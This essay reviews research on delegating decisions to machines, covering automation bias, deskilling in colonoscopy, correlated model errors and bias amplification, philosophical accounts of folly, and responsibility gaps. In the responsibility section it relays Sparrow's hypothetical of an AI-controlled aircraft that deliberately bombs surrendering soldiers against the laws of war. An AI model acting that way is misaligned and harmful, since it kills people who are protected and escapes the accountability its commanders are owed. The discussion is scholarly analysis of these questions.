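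False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers forget how rare the problem is. Suppose again that 2 in every 100 head scans show a bleed, and that a tool flags 95% of the bleeds and 10% of the clear scans. In 1,000 scans it will flag 19 of the 20 bleeds and 98 clear scans, so about five out of six alarms will be false. A doctor who learns to ignore the alarms will eventually ignore a real one. She will have made an error, but it began with whoever set the tool's sensitivity.

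### A simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on misuse, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people doing the same simulated flying task with or without a computer that monitored events and recommended what to do. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, 100 events required them to press a button. Half of the students had the aid, which failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

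Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct information was on their screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed the wrong advice all six times.

The NASA report shows that the students with the aid did better overall. The abstract of the published study says that the students without it did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The table gives the average number of errors per student, and its middle row is the last row minus the first.

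| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| All 100 | 11.3 | 16.3 |

Errors clearly moved here. The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and added about 6, nearly all of a kind that the other students hardly ever made. The scoring may partly explain this difference, since pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing a silent event. The result supports the weak version of the claim, but it supports the strong version only if the added errors were, on average, nearly twice as serious as the ones the aid prevented.

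Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, almost all of the pilots shut down the engine. They later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to go on. In a separate study, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

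Skitka's students underestimated the aid, thinking its directions were right about 82% of the time when they were right 94% of the time, so blind faith in the machine is not an obvious explanation for their errors. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention. When several tasks compete, people give less attention to the one a machine is handling, and the habit gets stronger each time this does no harm. A student then misses an event the aid didn't report because she has stopped checking the gauge. Inattention can explain commission errors too, since people may not look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem among experts as well as novices.

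A second experiment in Skitka's report fits this account. It tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of times they followed wrong advice from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid failed to report them. A warning can prompt someone to check a message that has just appeared, but it is much harder to remember to check when there is no message.

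*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 later studies, most of them about newer AI systems. It adds the effort of checking an output to the list of causes of automation bias. It also found that having the system explain its output often fails to reduce the bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

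### Do doctors lose their skills?

The most discussed modern test of Bainbridge's prediction about fading skill is in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A common AI tool highlights possible polyps on the video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies.

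Bainbridge would have expected this result, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the tool caused it. The two periods involved different patients. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study, counting those with AI, nearly doubled after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier, so something besides lost skill may have changed. Sánchez would call the result a "signal", meaning a finding that comes from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations.

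A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, whether or not these were adenomas.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
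|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before getting it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The trial does not settle the matter either. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with an AI tool later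 did better on their own than those who had trained without one. For now the evidence that doctors lose skill within months seems weak. No study of this length can test Bainbridge's larger worry, about people who never learn to do the job by hand.

A doctor can also lose skill before the loss causes any errors. If our emergency doctor has relied on her tool for five years and can no longer read a head scan well, her patients will suffer when the tool breaks down or gets a scan wrong. Until then, they may be better off. In Poland, any loss of skill would have affected patients immediately, because the doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without the tool.

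### When everyone makes the same mistake

Delegating decisions to a shared program can concentrate errors on the same people without changing the error rate. Suppose that three employers each wrongly reject 10% of able applicants, and that 1,000 able people apply to all three. There will be about 300 wrongful rejections. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all three reject a given applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so only about one person is likely to be rejected by all three. If the employers all use the same program, also with a 10% error rate, there will still be about 300 wrongful rejections, but they will all fall on the same 100 people, making an able applicant 100 times as likely to be rejected by all three.

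Real employers are not fully independent, since they may share prejudices or rely on the same few universities. So the true difference is smaller than a hundredfold, though it could still be large.

A monoculture is a landscape planted with a single crop, and agricultural scientists worry that one disease could destroy it all. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg, who led the bail study, and Manish Raghavan applied the word to many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They proved that this can make decisions worse overall, even if nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than any one decision-maker's own judgement.

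A simple example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one person from a large pool with one outstanding applicant. Each firm's interviewers pick her half of the time, independently of the other firm's. Both miss her a quarter of the time, so one of the firms hires her 75% of the time. An algorithm does better than either set of interviewers, ranking her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. But if both firms use it, the second firm to choose takes the algorithm's second choice instead of making an independent judgment, so one of them hires her only 72% of the time.

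Neither firm has a reason to stop using the algorithm on its own. When both use it, each has a 36% chance of hiring her. If one firm went back to its interviewers while its rival kept the algorithm, its chance would fall to 35%. If both went back, each would do better, with a 37.5% chance, but either could then raise its own chance to 45% by switching to the algorithm again.

This result depends on how good the algorithm is. If it ranked her first or second 80% of the time, the firms together would do better with it than with their interviewers. The proof shows that monoculture can cause harm but doesn't establish how often it does.

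Firms could avoid the problem by buying different systems, if those systems make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 with more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, models picking among them at random would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a hospital or an employer less than it appears to.

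Part of that agreement may come from the questions, because some have a wrong answer that tempts people as well as models. The 60% figure therefore doesn't establish that models are more alike than human experts are. Correlated errors also aren't necessarily more frequent. But the employers' example shows a drawback of delegation that no single employer's error rate would reveal.

### Biases that pass from people to machines and back

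Language models learn from what people write, and companies then train them further to be useful assistants. Either stage can introduce a bias. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to samples of Americans. Some dilemmas required a choice between breaking a moral rule and allowing a greater harm. People often prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, a tendency called omission bias (which is different from an omission error). The models showed this bias more strongly than the people did.

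Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, but the human participants did not. If one person asks whether to report a colleague's misconduct, and another in the same position asks whether to keep quiet about it, a model with this tendency may answer "no" to both and so give them opposite advice.

Whether the preference for inaction is an error depends on whether allowing harm really is better than causing it, which philosophers dispute. But advice that reverses when the question is reworded must be wrong at least once. Cheung and her co-authors compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably came from that training. If so, this is a good example of an error that has moved. People who would not have made it themselves can now get it from an adviser, because of choices made at a company they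 have never dealt with. (The companies have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may behave differently.)

A bias can also grow as it passes between people and machines. In 2024 Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on the whole, more happy or more sad. People answered "sad" slightly too often, 53% of the time. The researchers trained a program on those answers, and it classified the sets as sad 65% of the time. A new group then did the task while seeing the program's answers, and their rate of "sad" answers rose from about half at the start to 56% by the end. People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such shift.

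A program could exaggerate a slight bias in the answers it learns from. If 53 out of 100 people call a borderline set of faces sad, a program rewarded for matching their answers does best by calling it sad every time. The program is then more consistent than the people it learned from, which makes its bias easier for the next group to pick up. Here a program removed noise, as Kahneman hoped machines would, but in doing so it turned a slight bias into a larger one.

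This is strong evidence that an error can pass from people to a machine and back, although the task was artificial and the participants had little at stake. But in the same experiments, people's own judgements became more accurate when they worked with an accurate program.

### Are moved errors easier to deal with?

Defenders of delegation can accept that errors move and still favor it, because the errors that remain may be fewer, more visible and easier to correct. Skitka's figures support the claim that there are fewer errors, at least for a simple task. The cognitive scientist Norman (1989) argued that better design can reduce the new errors. Human colleagues keep telling each other what they are doing, but the automation of the 1980s gave its operators little such feedback. Norman thought automation should be made either more intelligent or less intelligent.

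The health programme that underestimated Black patients' needs is an example of a correction made in one place. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the fault, worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of those colleagues, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Retraining thousands of doctors who shared the same prejudice would have taken years and might not have worked.

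A second AI model can also catch some machine errors cheaply. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases in which a patient had both a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked to report everything important, four language models mentioned the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the danger in only 8% to 53% of cases. Radiologists are prone to the same failing. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added. But when a second AI model was asked to look for anything the first had left out, it recovered every missing finding in a test of 24 cases. A hospital could run a check like that on every scan, but it could rarely afford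 a second radiologist for each one.

The claim that machine errors are more visible is the weakest part of the reply. Anyone with access can run a program on 10,000 old cases and count its mistakes, which is impossible with a judge or a doctor. But someone has to have that access and think of running the test, and the health programme was already in wide use when Obermeyer and his colleagues examined it. Omission errors are especially hard for users to see, because a problem that neither they nor the machine detected leaves no record until the harm appears. Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model can give a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one.

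A supplier that can send a correction to every hospital overnight can also spread a new mistake that quickly. Hospitals can reduce this risk by installing updates at different times and comparing results, so that the first to update can warn the rest.

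## The case that folly is more than inaccuracy

Defenders and critics of delegation both count errors. Philosophers who write about folly think this can miss something, because a person can hold few false beliefs and still think badly. Elgin (1988), in *The epistemic efficacy of stupidity*, argued that stupid people might do better than clever ones if the aim of thinking were only to accept truths and reject falsehoods. A birdwatcher who tries to tell a willow warbler from a chiffchaff is often wrong, but she is a better birdwatcher than one who sorts everything into "bird" and "not a bird" and is almost never wrong.

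Writers on folly use several words for it. Kant wrote of *Dummheit*, translated as "stupidity", and French authors of *bêtise* or *sottise*. Some philosophers today distinguish stupidity from foolishness, though they disagree about the difference.

### Knowing rules and using them

Immanuel Kant defined stupidity in a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as a lack of the power of judgement, and wrote that there is no remedy for it. By judgement he meant the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a general rule. His examples are a physician, a judge and a statesman who know many fine rules but stumble when applying them.

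Kant thought that no school could teach judgement, because trying to teach it by rules leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a hospital has a rule that doctors must scan anyone who is confused after a blow to the head. A doctor who knows the rule still has to decide whether the man in front of her, who is drunk and mumbling, counts as confused. The hospital could add a second rule, that a patient is confused if he cannot say what day it is, but she must then decide whether it covers a man who has just flown in from Australia, or one who speaks little English. A third rule might deal with those patients, but she would have to apply that rule too. If applying a rule always required another rule, she could never start. At some point she must see that the case fits without relying on another rule. More rules cannot give her this ability, because she needs it to use any rule.

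Pakalski (2023), in *Kanta odpowiedź na pytanie*, finds the same argument in Kant's essay on theory and practice, which describes doctors and lawyers who did well in their studies but do not know what to do when asked for advice. According to a former student, Kant admired how a friend who worked on criminal cases could pick out the few details that mattered from thousands, and admitted that he would have found this hard himself.

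The regress shows that somebody must eventually apply a rule without consulting another one, but not that people are born with or without this ability. Nobody learns to recognise faces by following rules, and a young doctor may learn to recognise confusion by seeing many confused patients. Pakalski allows that people might acquire judgement through long practice. A hospital can also write rules that require less judgement, since "a temperature above 38 degrees" is easier to apply than "looks unwell". Kant identified a real failing, distinct from not knowing the facts or the rules, but his argument does not establish that it is incurable.

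### Why clever people act foolishly

The Austrian novelist Robert Musil gave a lecture on stupidity in Vienna on 17 March 1937, a year before Germany annexed Austria. Geisenhanslüke points out in *Schöndummheit* that Musil began with the problem that anyone who lectures on stupidity implies he is clever, which people generally take as a sign of stupidity.

Musil distinguished an honest stupidity from a "higher" one. Honest stupidity is slow and has few ideas. He illustrated it with a word-association test in which someone responded to "father" by saying that he had once thrown them down the stairs. Musil found something close to poetry in such answers. He considered the higher stupidity, which is found in intelligent people, far more dangerous. It occurs when people apply their intelligence to tasks that do not suit it, while their feelings pull them towards conclusions that their understanding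 is too weak to correct. A likely example is the industrialist Arnheim in Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*, who has an opinion on everything.

Musil's lecture describes stupidity more than it defines it. Grill (2013), in *Musil's «On Stupidity»*, finds that Musil rarely connects his ideas and that he mixes up the different kinds of stupidity, perhaps because it was dangerous to speak openly. His preparatory notes are much franker about politics. But Grill finds that the bad kind is consistently marked by closing a question too early, in the belief that one has understood everything.

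Psychologists have since tried to explain why clever people act this way. Robert Sternberg, who edited the 2002 book *Why Smart People Can Be So Stupid*, thought that success can lead clever people to believe that they know everything, can do whatever they like and will get away with it. One of his examples is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Sternberg called Chamberlain foolish, meaning that he lacked good sense, but not stupid, since he could give many reasons for his policy and persuaded many people of it.

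Keith Stanovich argued in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason but not whether they do so when it matters. He called the failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia". His example is John Allen Paulos, a mathematician who wrote popular books about how people misunderstand numbers and then lost a lot of money by buying more and more of a falling stock.

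Folly, as Sternberg and Stanovich explain it, is fairly close to inaccuracy. A man who thinks he cannot be caught has a false belief about himself, and Paulos was wrong about a share price. They differ from other people who make mistakes in that they had the ability to avoid theirs.

### Not caring about the truth

In *Anatomie della stoltezza* (Mulligan, 2016), the philosopher Kevin Mulligan argues that foolishness is a vice, whereas stupidity is only a lack of intelligence. He says every vice rests on an attitude. Cruelty rests on an attitude to other people's pain, and foolishness rests on indifference or aversion to knowledge and to related values such as clarity and precision.

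One of Mulligan's examples is the vain man, who enjoys praise but, unlike most of us, does not care whether he deserves it. Another is Sam, a rich, aging man who behaves as if his young mistress Maria loves him rather than his large flat. He tells his old friends that she loves him, and does not feel that he is lying. But he avoids Maria's cynical young friends, who would tell him the truth. The third is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour, although he has learned nothing new about them.

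Mulligan distinguishes having no wish to know something from wishing not to know it. Most of us have no wish to know how many tiles are on our neighbour's roof, and that isn't foolish. Sam wishes not to know why Maria stays with him, and he may even be better off not knowing. Mulligan grants that the fox has a good practical reason for changing his mind, because his life is more pleasant afterwards. On this account, foolishness can serve a person's other ends.

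An earlier article, *Ironie, valeurs cognitives et bêtise* (Mulligan, 2008), treats knowledge as the central value and says that truth, clarity and precision get their value from it. It also adds blindness and hostility to the foolish attitudes. It describes Musil's Arnheim as both very intelligent and very foolish.

Pascal Engel defends much the same view in *L'avenir du crétinisme*, which traces today's fool back to the *bel esprit*, a wit who cares only about being brilliant. The 17th-century philosopher Malebranche wrote that the wit and the stupid man are equally closed to the truth, but that the stupid man respects it while the wit despises it. Engel's modern examples are the French intellectuals whom the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont attacked in the 1990s for misusing scientific terms. He considers them learned and highly intelligent, but more interested in saying something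 new and surprising than in whether it was true.

Nobody can observe indifference directly, so this charge is easy to make against people one merely disagrees with. Engel's targets could answer that they were mistaken about the physics, or that they meant it as metaphor. The evidence against Sam is better because he avoids exactly the people who could correct him, which would be surprising if he wanted to know the truth. In *The Epistemology of Stupidity*, Engel (2016) treats stupidity as a defect of competence and foolishness as a failure to appreciate the goals of inquiry, but concedes that the two are often hard to separate. Someone who has never been good at telling strong reasons from weak ones may well stop caring about the difference.

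### Thinking with the wrong concept

Golob (2019), in *A New Theory of Stupidity*, argues that stupidity is going wrong for lack of the idea one needs, which can happen even to someone who cares about the truth and works hard. His standard case is the general who, as the saying goes, fights the last war. Douglas Haig, who had trained as a cavalryman, commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. Another general, Ian Hamilton, supposedly remarked that Haig thought of the trenches as "mobile operations at the halt". Haig knew that his men were not on horseback, but according to this story he still understood what they were doing in terms of cavalry warfare, and so undermined his own efforts.

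Historians disagree sharply about Haig, and Golob claims only that if Hamilton was right, Haig's conduct was stupid.

Golob defines a person or group as stupid, relative to a goal and a concept, if using the concept defeats the goal and they use it because they have no better concept for the job or only limited access to one. Someone has limited access if, for example, he once learned the better concept but can think in its terms only with effort. If Haig had fully understood trench warfare but used the old ideas to save himself work, he would have been negligent, and replacing him with a more energetic general would have helped. If the trouble was stupidity, a cleverer or harder-working general with the same training would probably have done no better. Golob therefore looks for the source of stupidity mainly in traditions, such as the training of British officers, and compares his approach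 to public health.

Stupidity in this sense is different from error. A man who skims an email and goes to the wrong room has made an error, but not because he lacked a concept. A general whose only idea about a battle was that it was a battle would be stupid, even though he believed nothing false.

Because the definition refers to goals, the same idea can be stupid for one purpose and shrewd for another. Golob imagines village elders who can explain illness only in terms of witches. This is stupid if they want to reduce illness, but it may work very well if they want to divert criticism from themselves. Golob doesn't address whether some goals are themselves stupid, because he thinks it is extremely hard to show that anyone ought to have a particular goal.

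The definition also has the awkward consequence that Aristotle's physics was stupid if it had the same aims as modern physics, since many of its concepts were unsuited to those aims. Golob replies that Aristotle may have had more modest aims. He adds that even if Aristotle was stupid, he was not to blame, because nobody in his day could have been expected to think of anything better. Haig could have done better, since some officers at the time, such as Willy Rohr on the German side, already thought about the trenches differently. These replies are reasonable, but they show how far Golob's sense of "stupid" is from the ordinary one, since people nearly always use the word to blame somebody.

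### Folly in government

The American historian Barbara Tuchman applied the idea to states. In *The March of Folly* (1984), she defined folly as a government's pursuit of a policy contrary to its own interests, and set three tests. People at the time must have seen that the policy was harmful. A workable alternative must have been available. And a group, rather than one ruler, must have pursued the policy beyond any one political lifetime. Her cases include Britain's loss of its American colonies and the United States' war in Vietnam. Edmund Burke urged Parliament in 1774 to drop the tax on tea, which raised little money and caused great resentment in the colonies.

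Tuchman meant her first test to prevent judgement by hindsight. The objection is that it does not, because almost every important policy has critics. Suppose that 100 policies each had serious opponents, and 10 ended in disaster. A historian who starts with the 10 disasters will find someone who predicted each of them, and may conclude that the governments were fools. But she would have found similar warnings about the 90 policies that turned out well. To show folly, she has to show that the critics had the better reasons given the evidence at the time, as Baron and Hershey would require of any decision.

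Her requirement that the policy last gives her a partial answer. A government may be unlucky in its first year, but by its tenth it has seen results, and if it ignores them, it can no longer claim that nobody could have known. Even so, a policy that looked hopeless for ten years and succeeded in the eleventh would not have appeared in her book, and people would probably praise the government for its resolve.

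### Two hospital directors

Suppose a hospital director wants above all to keep patients safe. He trained in factories and thinks of the emergency department as a production line, where a waiting patient is a fault. He has doctors send people home as soon as they are stable. A nurse shows him figures indicating that more patients are coming back seriously ill. He reads them carefully and accepts them, but because returning patients lengthen the queue, he decides that the line must run faster. Some of his doctors think of a diagnosis as something that becomes clear over several hours, and they suggest observation beds. He has never learned to think that way, so he sees the beds as storage for unfinished work.

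The director of a second hospital follows the same policy. He understands the case for observation beds well and suspects that the policy is harming patients. But he wants a prize that his hospital may win for short waits, so he stops opening the nurse's figures.

| Account of folly | Director who misunderstands the figures | Director who avoids the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement (Kant) | Possibly, if he misapplies the idea of a production line | No, he can see what the case requires |
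| Failure of intelligence (Musil) | Yes, if he thinks there is nothing more to understand | Yes, his wish for the prize overrules his understanding |
| Indifference or aversion to knowledge | No, he wants to know | Yes, he wishes not to know |
| Self-defeating concept | Yes, he has no better one | No, he has the concept he needs |
| Government folly (Tuchman) | Not while it is one man's policy | Not while it is one man's policy |
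| False confidence (Sternberg) | Only if he thinks he cannot be wrong | Yes, if he thinks he will get away with it |
| Failure to use one's reason (Stanovich) | Probably, since he never questions his own assumption | Yes, he avoids evidence against his policy |

Mulligan and Golob would disagree about both directors. Their disagreement has practical consequences because the directors need different things. The one who thinks in terms of production lines needs a new idea and would probably welcome it, while the one who wants the prize already has the idea, so explaining it to him again would waste time.

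The patients might suffer equally in both hospitals, and an audit that compared only the numbers of wrong discharges could not show any difference between the directors.

### Whether more information would help

Most of these writers hold that people can remain foolish even when they have more information. For some of them this is true by definition. The philosopher Steven Nadler, whose view appears in the Prindle Institute's *Reason, Listening and Fixing "How to Fix American Stupidity"*, describes a stupid person as someone who has access to all the information needed for a reasonable judgement and still fails to make one. Under that definition, no experiment could show that information cures stupidity, because anyone who judged reasonably once informed would not have been stupid.

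The director with the production line would not be helped by more figures of the kind he already has, because he would treat them as further reasons to hurry. But a week with a good emergency doctor might change how he understands them. Golob notes that some philosophers would count having a concept as a form of knowledge. If they are right, information can cure this kind of folly, provided that it includes the missing concept and not just more facts of the familiar sort.

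Giving the figures to the director who avoids them can stop the harm without curing his folly. If the nurse read them out at a board meeting, he might have to change the policy, and his patients would then be safer. But he would still wish he had not heard the figures, and might take care to miss the next meeting.

Some experiments suggest that skill alone does not protect people from folly. In a 2017 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When the same figures were about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most. Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results, so it only weakly supports the idea that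 ability makes matters worse. It fits better with the modest claim that people can have the skill to read the evidence and not use it.

### Is folly only bias?

A psychologist could accept all of this and still treat folly as ordinary bias. In psychology, a bias is a regular tendency to reason badly in a particular way, such as noticing only the evidence that suits one's opinion. Unlike statistical bias, it need not make judgements err in one direction on average. Engel, who rejects this view, calls it democratic because it makes stupidity a property of certain acts, which everyone sometimes commits, rather than of certain people.

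His example, from the psychologist Paolo Legrenzi, is Bill Clinton's conduct in the Lewinsky affair. Clinton was plainly intelligent, but he underestimated the risk, was too sure of himself, believed what he wanted to believe and gave in to temptation at the expense of his long-term interests. Familiar human weaknesses like these can also explain many of the philosophers' cases. Sam's belief about Maria looks like wishful thinking. Governments that persist with a failing policy, and investors like Paulos, may be reluctant to write off what they have already spent.

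Persistence in the face of information does not distinguish folly from bias either, since biases can also persist. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Engel points out that such errors persist in people who have studied logic and statistics.

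The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks many such errors come from the way researchers word their questions. When they ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people get it wrong. This gives a rough way to tell some biases from folly. If presenting the same facts more clearly removes the mistake, the person wanted the right answer and had the concepts to reach it. If someone prefers not to look at the figures, making them clearer would not help.

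Stanovich's research offers some support for this distinction. In the 1990s he and Richard West asked people to judge the quality of arguments on subjects they already had opinions about. Those who described themselves as willing to consider evidence against their own beliefs tended to do better, even after allowing for differences in ability. This suggests that concern for the truth varies between people and is partly separate from intelligence, though the measure relied on self-reports.

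The bias view probably explains most of what people call folly, including many of Tuchman's cases, and it has the advantage that psychologists can test it. It explains the vain man least well. Suppose he knows that a colleague did the work for which he is receiving a medal, and enjoys the applause as much as if he had done it himself. He has not misjudged the evidence or overestimated himself, and he already knows all the facts about the medal.

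## Rival views on who is responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong

The director who stopped opening the nurse's figures is easy to blame when patients come back seriously ill. Philosophers disagree far more about cases in which everyone tried carefully to find the truth and a machine still made a fatal mistake.

Suppose a third hospital wants a program to clear head scans without a doctor looking at them. Before the director agrees, her staff test the program on thousands of old scans. The hospital's doctors missed 30 of every 1,000 bleeds, and the program misses 10 (both figures are invented). An outside team gets the same result, and the supplier states the program's miss rate in the contract. The program keeps learning from new scans after the hospital installs it. The doctor on duty signs a discharge form for each patient the program clears, but the form does not show the scan.

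A year later the program clears a man with a large bleed, and he dies at home. He had a cochlear implant, a hearing device whose metal parts leave bright streaks on a scan. The program had learned to ignore such streaks from a series of patients with metal dental work, and it ignored the bleed among them. Nobody at the hospital or the supplier had foreseen this. Any doctor who opened the scan would have seen the bleed.

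### Nobody had enough control

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns as it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
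3. Therefore, for some of the harm that such machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

With ordinary products, Matthias says, responsibility depends on the operating instructions. If a man lights a candle and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions tell users what to expect and so give them control. But nobody can write complete instructions for a learning machine. Matthias imagines a lift system that studies the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. Because the system learns by trial and error, it has to make some errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but not that the lift will come on a given morning.

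On this view, everyone in the hospital case has a good excuse. The supplier built a sound program and disclosed its limits, the director tested it, and the doctor never saw the scan. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

One objection is that the director could predict that the program would miss about 10 bleeds in 1,000. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic does not guarantee against a particular error, and so does not help settle who is responsible. This reply seems too hasty, because we often blame people for taking a risk whether or not they knew exactly how it would turn out.

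Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not misidentified them, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be tried for the aircraft's decision. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not control the choice if the weapon really made it. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow adds that in war we owe even our enemies someone who answers for their deaths, and concludes that using such weapons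 would be wrong.

Sparrow's critics can object that his argument requires a weapon that is enough of an agent to relieve the commander of responsibility, yet not enough of one to bear any itself. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, the commander is responsible for it, as he would be for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow himself regards the weapons of 2007 this way. He replies that child soldiers are agents of the intermediate kind. They make their own choices, so their commander does not fully control them, but they are too young to be responsible. The example shows that such agents exist, but it gives less support to his conclusion, since most people would blame a commander who armed children for the civilians they killed. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command provides a way to divide responsibility for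 what autonomous weapons do.

### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, all of which could occur at once in the hospital case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The supplier, the director and the doctor all have good excuses |
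| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The doctor cannot tell the widow why the program cleared the scan |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to the public | The supplier treats the program as a trade secret, so the health minister has nothing to report |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The engineers think safety is the hospital's job, and the hospital thinks it is theirs |

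Each of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns while in use. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute a little to a harm that none of them seems to blame for it. Closing one gap does not close the others. If the supplier opened its program to inspection, the widow might find out why her husband died, but that would not make anyone blameworthy.

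Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". The arrangement must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, such as a patient's safety. At least one person involved must understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. She must also be capable of doing what her role demands, so a doctor who signs forms without seeing the scans would not qualify. This requirement addresses the possible objection that the condition only names a scapegoat in advance.

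### Someone chose to use it

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept them but see little reason to worry. The doubters' simplest argument is that people can be responsible for the results of a risk they knowingly took, even if they could not predict exactly what would happen. Somebody knowingly decided to use the AI system, so somebody is responsible for the harm it does. Similarly, a man who fires a rifle into the air above a crowded street cannot tell where the bullet will land, but we blame him if it hits someone.

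In a related argument from 2019, Johannes Himmelreich held that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm because they are in command of it, even though they do not pick its targets. He left aside the question of what they would need to know. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice with several forms, which can adapt to new kinds of machine. If he is right, responsibility does not disappear just because there is no one to blame, since blame is only one form of it.

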